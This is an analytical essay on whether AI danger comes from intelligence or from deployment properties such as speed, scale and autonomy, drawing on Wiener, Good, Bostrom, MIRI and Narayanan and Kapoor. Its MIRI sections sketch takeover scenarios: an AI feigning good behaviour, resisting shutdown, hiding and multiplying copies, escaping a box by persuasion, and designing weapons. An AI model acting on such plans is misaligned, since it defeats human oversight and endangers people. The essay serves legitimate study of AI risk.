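# Does AI danger come from intelligence or from speed, scale and autonomy?

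## What intelligence and deployment mean here

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about what would make it dangerous. Many point to intelligence, especially the prospect of a system that can out-plan anyone trying to stop it. Others point to how people use AI systems: how fast the systems act, how many copies run, and how much they do before anyone checks. On this view, even a fairly stupid system could do enormous harm under the wrong conditions.

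Two hypothetical systems illustrate the disagreement. The first is a model that answers biology questions better than any living biologist. It has no internet access and outputs only text, which one scientist reads before acting on it. The second is a short program at a bank that freezes accounts by a single rule. It checks a million transactions an hour, and staff review its decisions once a day. If the rule misfires once in ten thousand transactions, the program wrongly freezes a hundred accounts an hour, or 2,400 between reviews. A clerk with the same error rate who handled ten transactions an hour would make one such mistake in about a thousand hours of work.

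Each case needs its own threat model, which is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what would have to fail for it to happen. At the bank, the harm comes from a bad rule that is applied quickly and checked late, and a supervisor who checked every hour would limit the damage to about a hundred accounts. More frequent checking would help much less with the biology model. The scientist already reads every answer, but an answer could be wrong, or even designed to mislead, in a way that no living biologist would notice.

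### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do when it tries, measured by its success on tasks | A model that solves 90 of 100 new physics problems has more of it than one that solves 40. | The model |
| Generality | The breadth of tasks over which a system is capable | A program that plays superb Go and nothing else has almost none. | The model |
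| Autonomy | How much a system does without a person approving or checking each step | An assistant that sends emails has more than one that leaves drafts. | Its use |
| Affordances | The actions open to a system in its setting, such as tools, accounts, money and network access | A company that gives a chatbot a payment card adds one. | Its use |
| Speed | How many steps a system completes in a given time | A trading program places a thousand orders while a trader reads one. | Mostly its use: hardware and settings matter as well as the model |
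| Scale | How many copies run, and how many people or processes depend on them | A triage model in 300 hospitals has more than the same model in one clinic. | Its use |
| Replication | Making further running copies, whether people or the system itself does it | An engineer starts fifty more copies of a model on rented servers. | Its use, though a system that copies itself also needs the capability |

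Many authors use "intelligence" for what is listed in the table as capability. The deployment properties are speed, scale, autonomy, access (who may use a system) and the cost of copying the system. They describe how people use a system rather than how clever it is. Scale brings the problem of correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they share the same flaw. If the triage model misreads one kind of scan, it does so in all 300 hospitals.

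Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has around it. Affordances are part of how a model is used, and they determine which of its capabilities it can express. Apollo therefore separates all the behaviours a system could exhibit from those it actually produces. The biology model might be able to order DNA from a supplier, for example, but it can't do so without a network connection.

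In practice, even capability is hard to separate completely from deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies to AI a related distinction that philosophers draw between being able to do something in general and being able to do it on a particular occasion. For example, a batter may be able to hit home runs in general but be unable to hit one off the next pitch. A test score records what a model managed with the tools, time and instructions the tester gave it, so the score depends somewhat on the setting.

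Autonomy is a more confusing term, because authors use it both for what a system *could* do unaided and for what people *let* it do unaided. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate scales for the AI agents reviewed at ExxonMobil. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out multi-step tasks, rather than only answering questions.) One scale rates technical ability in five steps, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. The other rates what the company allows, from "hands on", where a person starts every task, to "mind off", where people only set policies. An agent's ability limits what it may be allowed to do, but reviewers also consider how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A coding agent's changes to a code repository are usually easy to reverse, while an agent's commands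 to a chemical process are not. The company can therefore restrict a strong agent tightly while letting a weaker one work independently within narrow limits. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employees, who often need approval for things they could easily do alone.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. They rank agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. One of their examples is close to the bank program. An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised.

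Regulators have not settled whether autonomy and copying belong to a model's capabilities or to its deployment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes, includes "capabilities to operate autonomously" in its list of model capabilities. It also includes the degree of autonomy, as part of human oversight, in a separate list of affordances and other features of the setting. Copying is in both lists too, as self-replication among the capabilities and scalability among the affordances.

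Some evidence suggests that autonomy in practice changes partly independently of model capability. The longest uninterrupted work sessions in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase was smooth across several model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic reasons that better models alone would have produced a jump at each release, so it also credits users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't cleanly separate autonomy from capability, because Anthropic was also improving the product around the model during this period.

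Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate real systems from 0 to 5 on several of these properties. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, gets 3 for both. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for generality. It also gets 1 for "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Efficacy is close to what other authors call power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, as distinct from capability. The ratings are rough judgements, but they show why a single score is not enough to describe a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the profile of a single underlying model may "vary hugely" with its tools and setting.

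### Wiener and Good

Both sides of the disagreement predate every system in that comparison. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the comforting belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made.

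Wiener's argument starts from speed. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people. People may eventually work out why a machine did what it did, but not necessarily before it finishes. Their criticism may then come too late to be useful, just as a driver may react too late to keep a car from hitting a wall. Wiener insisted that machines can outrun people in this way "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

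An off switch does not solve this, because to stop a machine in time, a person must also know when to use the switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because his limbs send back no signal of their position. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is slow by a computer's standards, as long as the bottles pile up faster than the news reaches the owner.

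The learning machines Wiener discussed were narrow and, by later standards, weak. Checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and chess programs played at a fair amateur level. But speed was only part of his argument. In the same article, he compares intelligent machines to slaves and writes that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener thought machines would come closer to dominating people as they worked at a higher psychological level, so anyone who leaves intelligence out of the explanation of AI danger can't easily cite him as a predecessor.

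I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave intelligence the central place in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the paper as the source of that concept. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Superintelligence, a term now used for much the same idea, means AI far more capable than the best humans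 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The first step of this argument doesn't require high speed or many copies. One ultraintelligent machine working at a human pace would still, by definition, be a better designer than its makers, though its speed would affect how soon the explosion came. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. The machines of 1965 were therefore already fast, but they lacked something else the explosion required.

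Although Good warned of the danger, he also wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He made an earlier version of the argument in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*. There he said the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### Powerful AI as a bundle

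It is harder to keep the two arguments apart today, because the systems that people worry about are supposed to have all of these properties at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supplied a clear example in an essay of 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" by a list of features that runs through nearly every row of the table above:

- capability and generality: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
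- affordances: it has every interface that a person working remotely has, including internet access, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer;
- autonomy: it takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification only as necessary;
- replication, scale and speed: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

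Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser responding to 50 million such people, each able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

The scenario would alarm almost anyone, but it doesn't show the adviser which ingredient to be alarmed about. Readers will disagree about how much danger would remain if the geniuses were replaced by 50 million average clerks working at the same speed, or by a single genius who works at an ordinary pace and only answers letters. Amodei has little reason to separate the ingredients, since he expects them to arrive together because the computers used for training can run the copies once training ends. He locates the danger in "the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability". Other definitions also combine ingredients, including some definitions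 of artificial general intelligence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent. This is reasonable for a forecast, but someone choosing safety measures still has to know which ingredient to remove.

### What depends on the answer

Much of current safety practice starts from capability. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, or of training compute used as a proxy for it, at which extra safety duties begin. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers with published safety policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements it analyses. Under OpenAI's policy, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model counts as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and the company must then halt further development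 until its safeguards meet the standard for that level. This classification depends on what the model can do, regardless of how many people will use it or how much they will let it do unsupervised.

If deployment matters more, a single assessment of a model is less useful, because the same model could be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. Someone would have to reassess a system each time it got new tools or more autonomy. Apollo Research recommends auditing proposals to change a system's affordances, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. The tests would also have to change. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and a benchmark score does not show how much an agent involves its user.

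What a government limits and monitors depends on which of the two it worries about. A government worried about capability would restrict the training of stronger models and monitor training runs and test results. One worried about deployment would restrict a model's permissions, rate of action and number of copies, and would track how many hospitals or banks depend on it. The European Code covers both concerns. It separately lists risks that grow with a model's capabilities, risks that grow with its reach, and risks that can materialise faster than anyone can respond, and a single risk can belong to all three groups.

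## The case that intelligence is the source of danger

People who see intelligence as the danger usually expect a dangerous AI to be fast, widely copied and well connected too, and they treat those properties as consequences of capability. They argue that once a system can out-plan people, it can get money, computers and copies of itself, and nobody can reliably take them away.

The best-known academic statement of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Problem* (2025) is a shorter statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue for it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and answer objections in a long online supplement.

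MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that a system good at long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals tenaciously. Developers can't yet reliably choose those goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with people and win. The AI needn't be malicious. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

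Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a modest mental advantage. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The first two columns below follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, and the third matches each superpower to the terms defined earlier.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | What it would gain |
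|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own mind | Capability |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Better use of everything else |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Autonomy, and people who act for it |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Affordances, and room for more copies |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | New affordances |
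| Economic productivity | Earning money | Affordances |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A program that hacks better than any single expert, but worse than all the world's security staff together, doesn't qualify. However, an AI could start with only some of the six superpowers. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it might build the social skills it lacked.

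### Failures that nobody can repair

Engineers usually learn from accidents. One argument for putting intelligence first starts from this fact:

1. People notice ordinary failures and repair them before the harm becomes irrecoverable.
2. A failure escapes repair only if the system anticipates the repair and prevents it, by hiding the fault or by disabling the people who would fix it.
3. To do that to a whole society, a system must be more capable than the people in it.
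4. Therefore only a system with superhuman ability can do irrecoverable harm.

"Irrecoverable" has to mean something like extinction or a permanent loss of control. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that decimates the population. They treat even this as a possible warning, because the survivors could still change course. They don't expect a warning from a superintelligence, because they think it wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down.

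The second premise depends on the system having a reason to resist repair, and MIRI argues that pursuing a goal gives it one. Switching the system off or changing its goal would make the original goal less likely to be achieved, so a good planner will treat either as an obstacle. Developers will notice a weak system's clumsy resistance, but a strong system will behave well until it can resist successfully.

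*A Closer Look at Before and After*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that researchers can only experiment safely on AI that is too weak to kill them, but their methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so. The article compares this to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

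Yet Bob is no cleverer as a dictator than he was in the town. Only his options have changed, so the comparison supports a worry about affordances at least as well as one about intelligence. A critical essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, includes both concerns when it restates the argument as a claim that AI will become much more powerful and have much broader affordances than it had in training. Intelligence also plays a separate part in Yudkowsky and Soares's account. They expect an AI's mind to change considerably as it becomes superintelligent, so what researchers learned about the earlier mind may no longer apply.

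Slow progress might reduce the danger, since people would see many clumsy attempts before a competent one. MIRI points to Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Progress in chess was slower. Programs were already fair amateurs when Wiener wrote in 1960, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. A defender of the argument, in an exchange reproduced in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, replies that even if progress is continuous, lessons from the safe period must still carry over to the dangerous one.

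This is true, but it doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail. The patients who take a new drug always differ somewhat from those in the trials, and the drug usually works anyway. The argument needs a reason to expect *this* difference to matter. Deception would be a very good one, because a deceptive system's behaviour would change just when people could no longer correct it. The argument is therefore much stronger for systems that already have hidden aims.

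The first premise is harder to defend, partly because of what Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write. They contrast AI companies with the US aviation regulator, which investigates every crash and keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. When a model misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. Chatbots were still flattering users in August 2025, months after high-profile cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. If companies can't properly repair a chatbot that isn't resisting them, serious harm can build up without an AI out-planning anyone.

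The second premise also leaves out Wiener's concern that a machine may finish doing damage before anyone understands it. A defender of the premise could reply that such accidents stay limited because nothing in them adapts to the response. That seems right for a program that wrongly freezes bank accounts, but less obviously so if hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the same faulty system.

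### How a capable system could get money, copies and access

On the intelligence view, the deployment properties offer little protection because a capable system could obtain them for itself:

1. A system can get money, access and computers to run copies on through cognitive work, such as trading, persuasion and hacking.
2. A sufficiently capable system would be better at this work than the people guarding those things.
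3. It would have a reason to do the work, whatever its final goal.
4. Therefore limits on its deployment will not last.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how this might happen. The AI first avoids alarming anyone. It gets a copy running somewhere its developers can't see, then compresses its code so that more copies can run on ordinary machines, perhaps including one in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people who don't know about each other to do small tasks that arouse no suspicion, until it controls its own supply chains. By then, shutting down the original computers would not stop it.

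A simpler argument doesn't require the AI to steal anything. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* argues that the hard part of computing is usually getting a machine to do something at all, and that speed and volume soon follow. It estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after the model's release. It predicts that if some future model needed a million copies to take over the world, a million would be running before long.

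This forecast is reasonable because it requires only ordinary commercial demand. But here the company obtains the copies, and it can decide to run fewer. If the AI needed a million copies, a limit on copies would stop it, at least until it could get around the limit.

MIRI's own picture of a superintelligence has a similar complication, because its minimum version is superhuman only in speed and numbers. MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists, no cleverer than the best people alive, who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. MIRI does expect a real superintelligence to have better thoughts as well.

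### Why restrictions might not hold

Developers could respond by keeping a system under tight restrictions. The case against relying on this runs as follows:

1. A useful system must affect the world somehow, even if only through its answers.
2. People can block only the harmful effects that they foresee or recognise.
3. A system much more capable than they are can find harmful effects that they would miss.
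4. Therefore no restriction reliably contains a system that is both useful and far more capable than its designers.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that perfect containment is possible. You could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, but then the AI couldn't do useful work such as curing cancer. Suppose instead that it may talk to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. If no human could have devised the inventions, Alice won't fully understand what she is building. The AI can then act on the world through her, even if it never persuades her to break a rule.

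Yudkowsky also reports that he played a boxed AI in a private chat, persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out, and won a $20 bet. This shows that an ordinary human can persuade a gatekeeper, though trained guards with more at stake might behave differently. The argument about Alice doesn't rely on this result.

The argument is weakest where answers are much easier to check than to produce. If an AI finds the prime factors of a huge number, anyone can check them by multiplying them together. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, however the proof was found. Developers could therefore get some useful work out of an untrusted system, though they would still have to secure the computers it runs on. But no comparable check exists for a new drug or an economic plan, and those are closer to what people hope superintelligence will provide.

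### Takeover, self-improvement and new weapons

These arguments lead to different threat models, and superhuman ability is necessary at a different step in each.

The central scenario is takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's version, in which researchers build an AI that gets better and better at improving itself. The AI later becomes the main source of its own improvement and gains any superpowers it lacks. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be well behaved, and finally acts openly, perhaps by killing people to remove opposition.

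Much of an AI takeover would not require exceptional intelligence. A system can acquire a bad goal by accident, and MIRI notes that even relatively unintelligent people can lie low until they get a chance to seize power. The system would need superhuman intelligence to stay hidden from experts who can inspect its internals and, once discovered, to defeat organised resistance, including armies.

Runaway self-improvement, which Good described in 1965, harms nobody directly but can lead to dangerous abilities. At first it needs only AI that can do the work of a company's existing researchers. It needs superhuman AI when progress has to continue beyond what those researchers could have achieved.

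There are serious doubts about whether it would. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a sceptic's argument that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would soon be waiting for the same machines. New ideas also get harder to find, so each one requires more experiments. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough for superintelligence across all domains.

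If these doubts are correct, people would have more time to prepare but might still face a superintelligence eventually. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called self-improvement only one factor in how a system gains capability. He noted that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without it.

The last threat model is a weapon that no human could have designed. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 example, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the atmosphere and enter people's bloodstreams. The design is the only step beyond human ability, since an ordinary person could place the order and mix the proteins.

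A human attacker could ask for such a weapon, so this threat doesn't require an AI with bad goals. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers the fundamental danger to be the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system goes out of control. Of the three threat models, this one gives the clearest reason to blame capability, because the AI needs neither autonomy nor multiple copies. But the attacker does need access to the AI, and if it only makes a *known* weapon easier to build, a competent human expert could have given the same help.

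### Could a brilliant mind do much by itself?

Nintil takes AI risk seriously but argues that it depends on the environment. A small datacentre containing an advanced AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and not much in seventeenth-century London. The danger comes from combining such a system with a connected society, where people can rent computers anonymously and often know each other only through screens.

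Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people are supplying the connections willingly. They write that fifteen years earlier, sceptics insisted nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. AI companies now work hard to connect their models to the internet and let them run code, while Microsoft and Apple promote assistants that can see a user's email, photos and calendar. This is a convincing description of how companies behave.

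The argument also concedes that people could withhold access, since they are the ones who supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company that kept its AI tightly restricted would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor. They may be right, but this is a claim about competition between companies, and it would hold for any profitable technology, whether or not it is intelligent.

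Experiments are a harder constraint to remove, because nobody can supply the results of one that hasn't been run. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that fast thinkers would still have to wait for some results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster.

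The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's nation of scientists. At ten thousand times human speed, they would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. But if just 1% of the time in a normal research project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, the project could go at most a hundred times faster, or about two years of progress a week. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but it would leave governments much more time to react.

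Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever system to reduce the time spent waiting for test results. It could find the answer in existing data, run many tests at once or invent quicker ones. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early on a fifteen-year schedule and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. This shows that good researchers can reduce such delays, though the human researchers saved only about an eighth of the scheduled time.

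Nintil finds that plenty of danger remains without the most speculative abilities. The essay assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much and that it persuades no better than the best con artist. The AI's remaining advantages are superior planning, an excellent memory and speed. Speed matters a good deal, because a system that took a year to choose each move wouldn't be much of a threat.

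### Would it try to gain power?

The argument about money, copies and access depends on the system having a reason to pursue them. A model could be excellent at hacking and still hack only when someone asked it to.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky and Soares write that drivers have different destinations but almost all of them stop for fuel. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and faces fewer rivals. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them.

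Stockfish is a counterexample to the idea that any system that pursues a goal relentlessly will resist being shut down. It searches relentlessly for winning moves but never acts to stop anyone from closing the program, because its plans cover only moves on the board. A system would resist shutdown only if its plans also covered the computers it runs on and the people who could turn them off. An AI that manages year-long projects in the real world would probably have to consider both, so Stockfish gives much less reason to expect that such an AI would allow itself to be shut down.

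In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence more generally. He notes that leading arguments begin from the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. This falls well short of showing that an agent will try to take over. For example, most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few rob banks. The risks deter some people, and others have scruples or already have enough.

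Yudkowsky and Soares can answer part of this. A superintelligence might run little risk, and they doubt that developers can give it scruples. It is harder to say whether it could ever have enough resources. Their argument works best for open-ended preferences, which more resources can always satisfy further. They expect an AI to end up caring about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, and one open-ended preference among them could be sufficient to keep it seeking more. But that is a prediction about what training produces, and it doesn't follow from the system's intelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, acknowledged that earlier arguments for drives such as resource acquisition were "primarily philosophical" and set out to formalize them mathematically. Mathematics can show what follows from a given set of goals, but not which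 goals a trained system will have.

### What would count against this view

Good behaviour by AI systems is weak evidence that they are safe, because a system that was patiently scheming would behave well too. MIRI says that no amount of testing in toy environments can show whether a superintelligence is friendly. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and Soares treat cheating and lying by today's models as warning signs. A theory compatible with both good and bad behaviour is hard to test, though some observations would still count against it.

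A disaster that permanently crippled civilisation would refute the claim that harm is irrecoverable only when a system out-plans its operators, if the system that caused it had no ability to anticipate them.

A test that is much easier to run does not depend on the system's goals. Researchers could instruct successive models to break out of restrictions designed by people, and reward them for succeeding. If models far better than human experts at hacking and persuasion kept failing, it would be harder to believe that capable systems can always out-think their restrictions. A model might fail deliberately, so researchers would also want evidence about its internal reasoning.

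It would also be informative if systems well beyond the best humans in most fields had real access to money, servers and the internet for years, and took nothing they didn't need for their work. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the systems were waiting. But in *Instrumental Convergence* they say that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans and would urgently want to stop people from building rivals. They think this urgency might even force a young AI to act prematurely. The longer such systems took nothing extra, the less plausible it would be that they were only waiting.

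## The case that deployment is the source of danger

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to take the access it needs. People who see deployment as the main source of danger worry more about access that people grant, often to a system that isn't capable enough for the job. Such a system can do harm without having hidden aims or outwitting anyone.

### Machines that are too stupid for their jobs

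The computer scientist Alan Bundy argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the real threat comes from machines that are "too dumb". Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could only play chess, and a person had to move its pieces. People who see a machine win at a hard game tend to assume it is clever in other ways, and then use it for tasks it does badly. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't designed to handle.

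Bundy thought such mistakes threatened individuals, not humanity, unless a stupid machine had the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have had to act within seconds, so no person could have checked its decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but with those systems a person could still call off the response.

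The geese incident is good evidence for the deployment view. The detector failed, but the way people had deployed it prevented a disaster. If they had wired the same detector to an automatic launch order, it could have killed millions with no change in its intelligence.

Bundy's wider forecast, that AI would remain a collection of narrow machines, has held up less well, since a single general-purpose model can now write software, comment on treatment plans and prove new theorems. But his warning about the missile shield doesn't depend on that forecast. It applies as long as the detector is occasionally wrong and nobody has time to overrule it.

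Mark Bishop, an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* in reply to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could supersede humanity. Bishop believes computers will never reproduce all of human thought, because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He still accepts that AI may threaten humanity's existence, since badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis when "pitted against each other".

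Suppose two rival states each have a system that goes up one alert level whenever the other side does. A single false alarm will send both to the top. If there are five levels and each step takes a second, the whole escalation takes about ten seconds, and neither system has to understand what a war is. You can reject Bishop's view of the mind (the claim about mathematical insight looks especially weak now) and still accept what he says about weapons.

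### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the deployment view in the most detail. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as organisations gradually adopt it, and that people can stay in charge of it. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

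The essay replaces the word "intelligence" with two ideas, capability and power. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Machines, too, can have a lot of one and little of the other. The biology model described earlier, whose answers go to one careful scientist, is highly capable but has very little power. The bank program that freezes accounts has a great deal of power but very little capability.

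Narayanan and Kapoor restate the fear of superintelligence as a causal chain:

1. AI systems become more and more capable.
2. Their capability brings them more and more power.
3. Their power leads to a loss of human control.

Like people who fear superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They say those people doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power, and so put their hopes in alignment, meaning methods for getting a powerful system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment will always be unreliable as a main defence, but that society can stop capability from turning into power.

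Much of their case rests on how slowly organisations hand over important decisions to AI. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Such caution is often justified. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Caution also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to make each expansion onto real roads safe, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours.

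Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to get access to important work only after proving reliable in less important work. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They see many ways to supervise such systems without either approving every action or trusting the model completely, including audits, monitoring and older engineering methods such as fail-safes and least privilege. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, which should make supervision easier.

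The paperclip example deals well with a literal-minded machine, but much less well with the patient deceiver that MIRI describes, which would behave well until it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to help catch it lying, and add defences outside it. These are advantages, but past technologies are a poor guide to whether they will be enough, because technologies such as the electric motor could not deceive their developers.

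### Marketing emails and scams

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already applied similar reasoning to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent project deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

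They describe a similar problem with disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material.

People who see deployment as the source of danger would put most defences where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and blacklists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's requests afterwards, and hundreds of requests reveal far more about someone's purpose than one does.

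The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than blocking all emails would.

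In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. Blanket statements that exclude either don't help anyone choose. The correction about intimate images somewhat supports O'Keefe, because it replaces a principle with a comparison of drawbacks.

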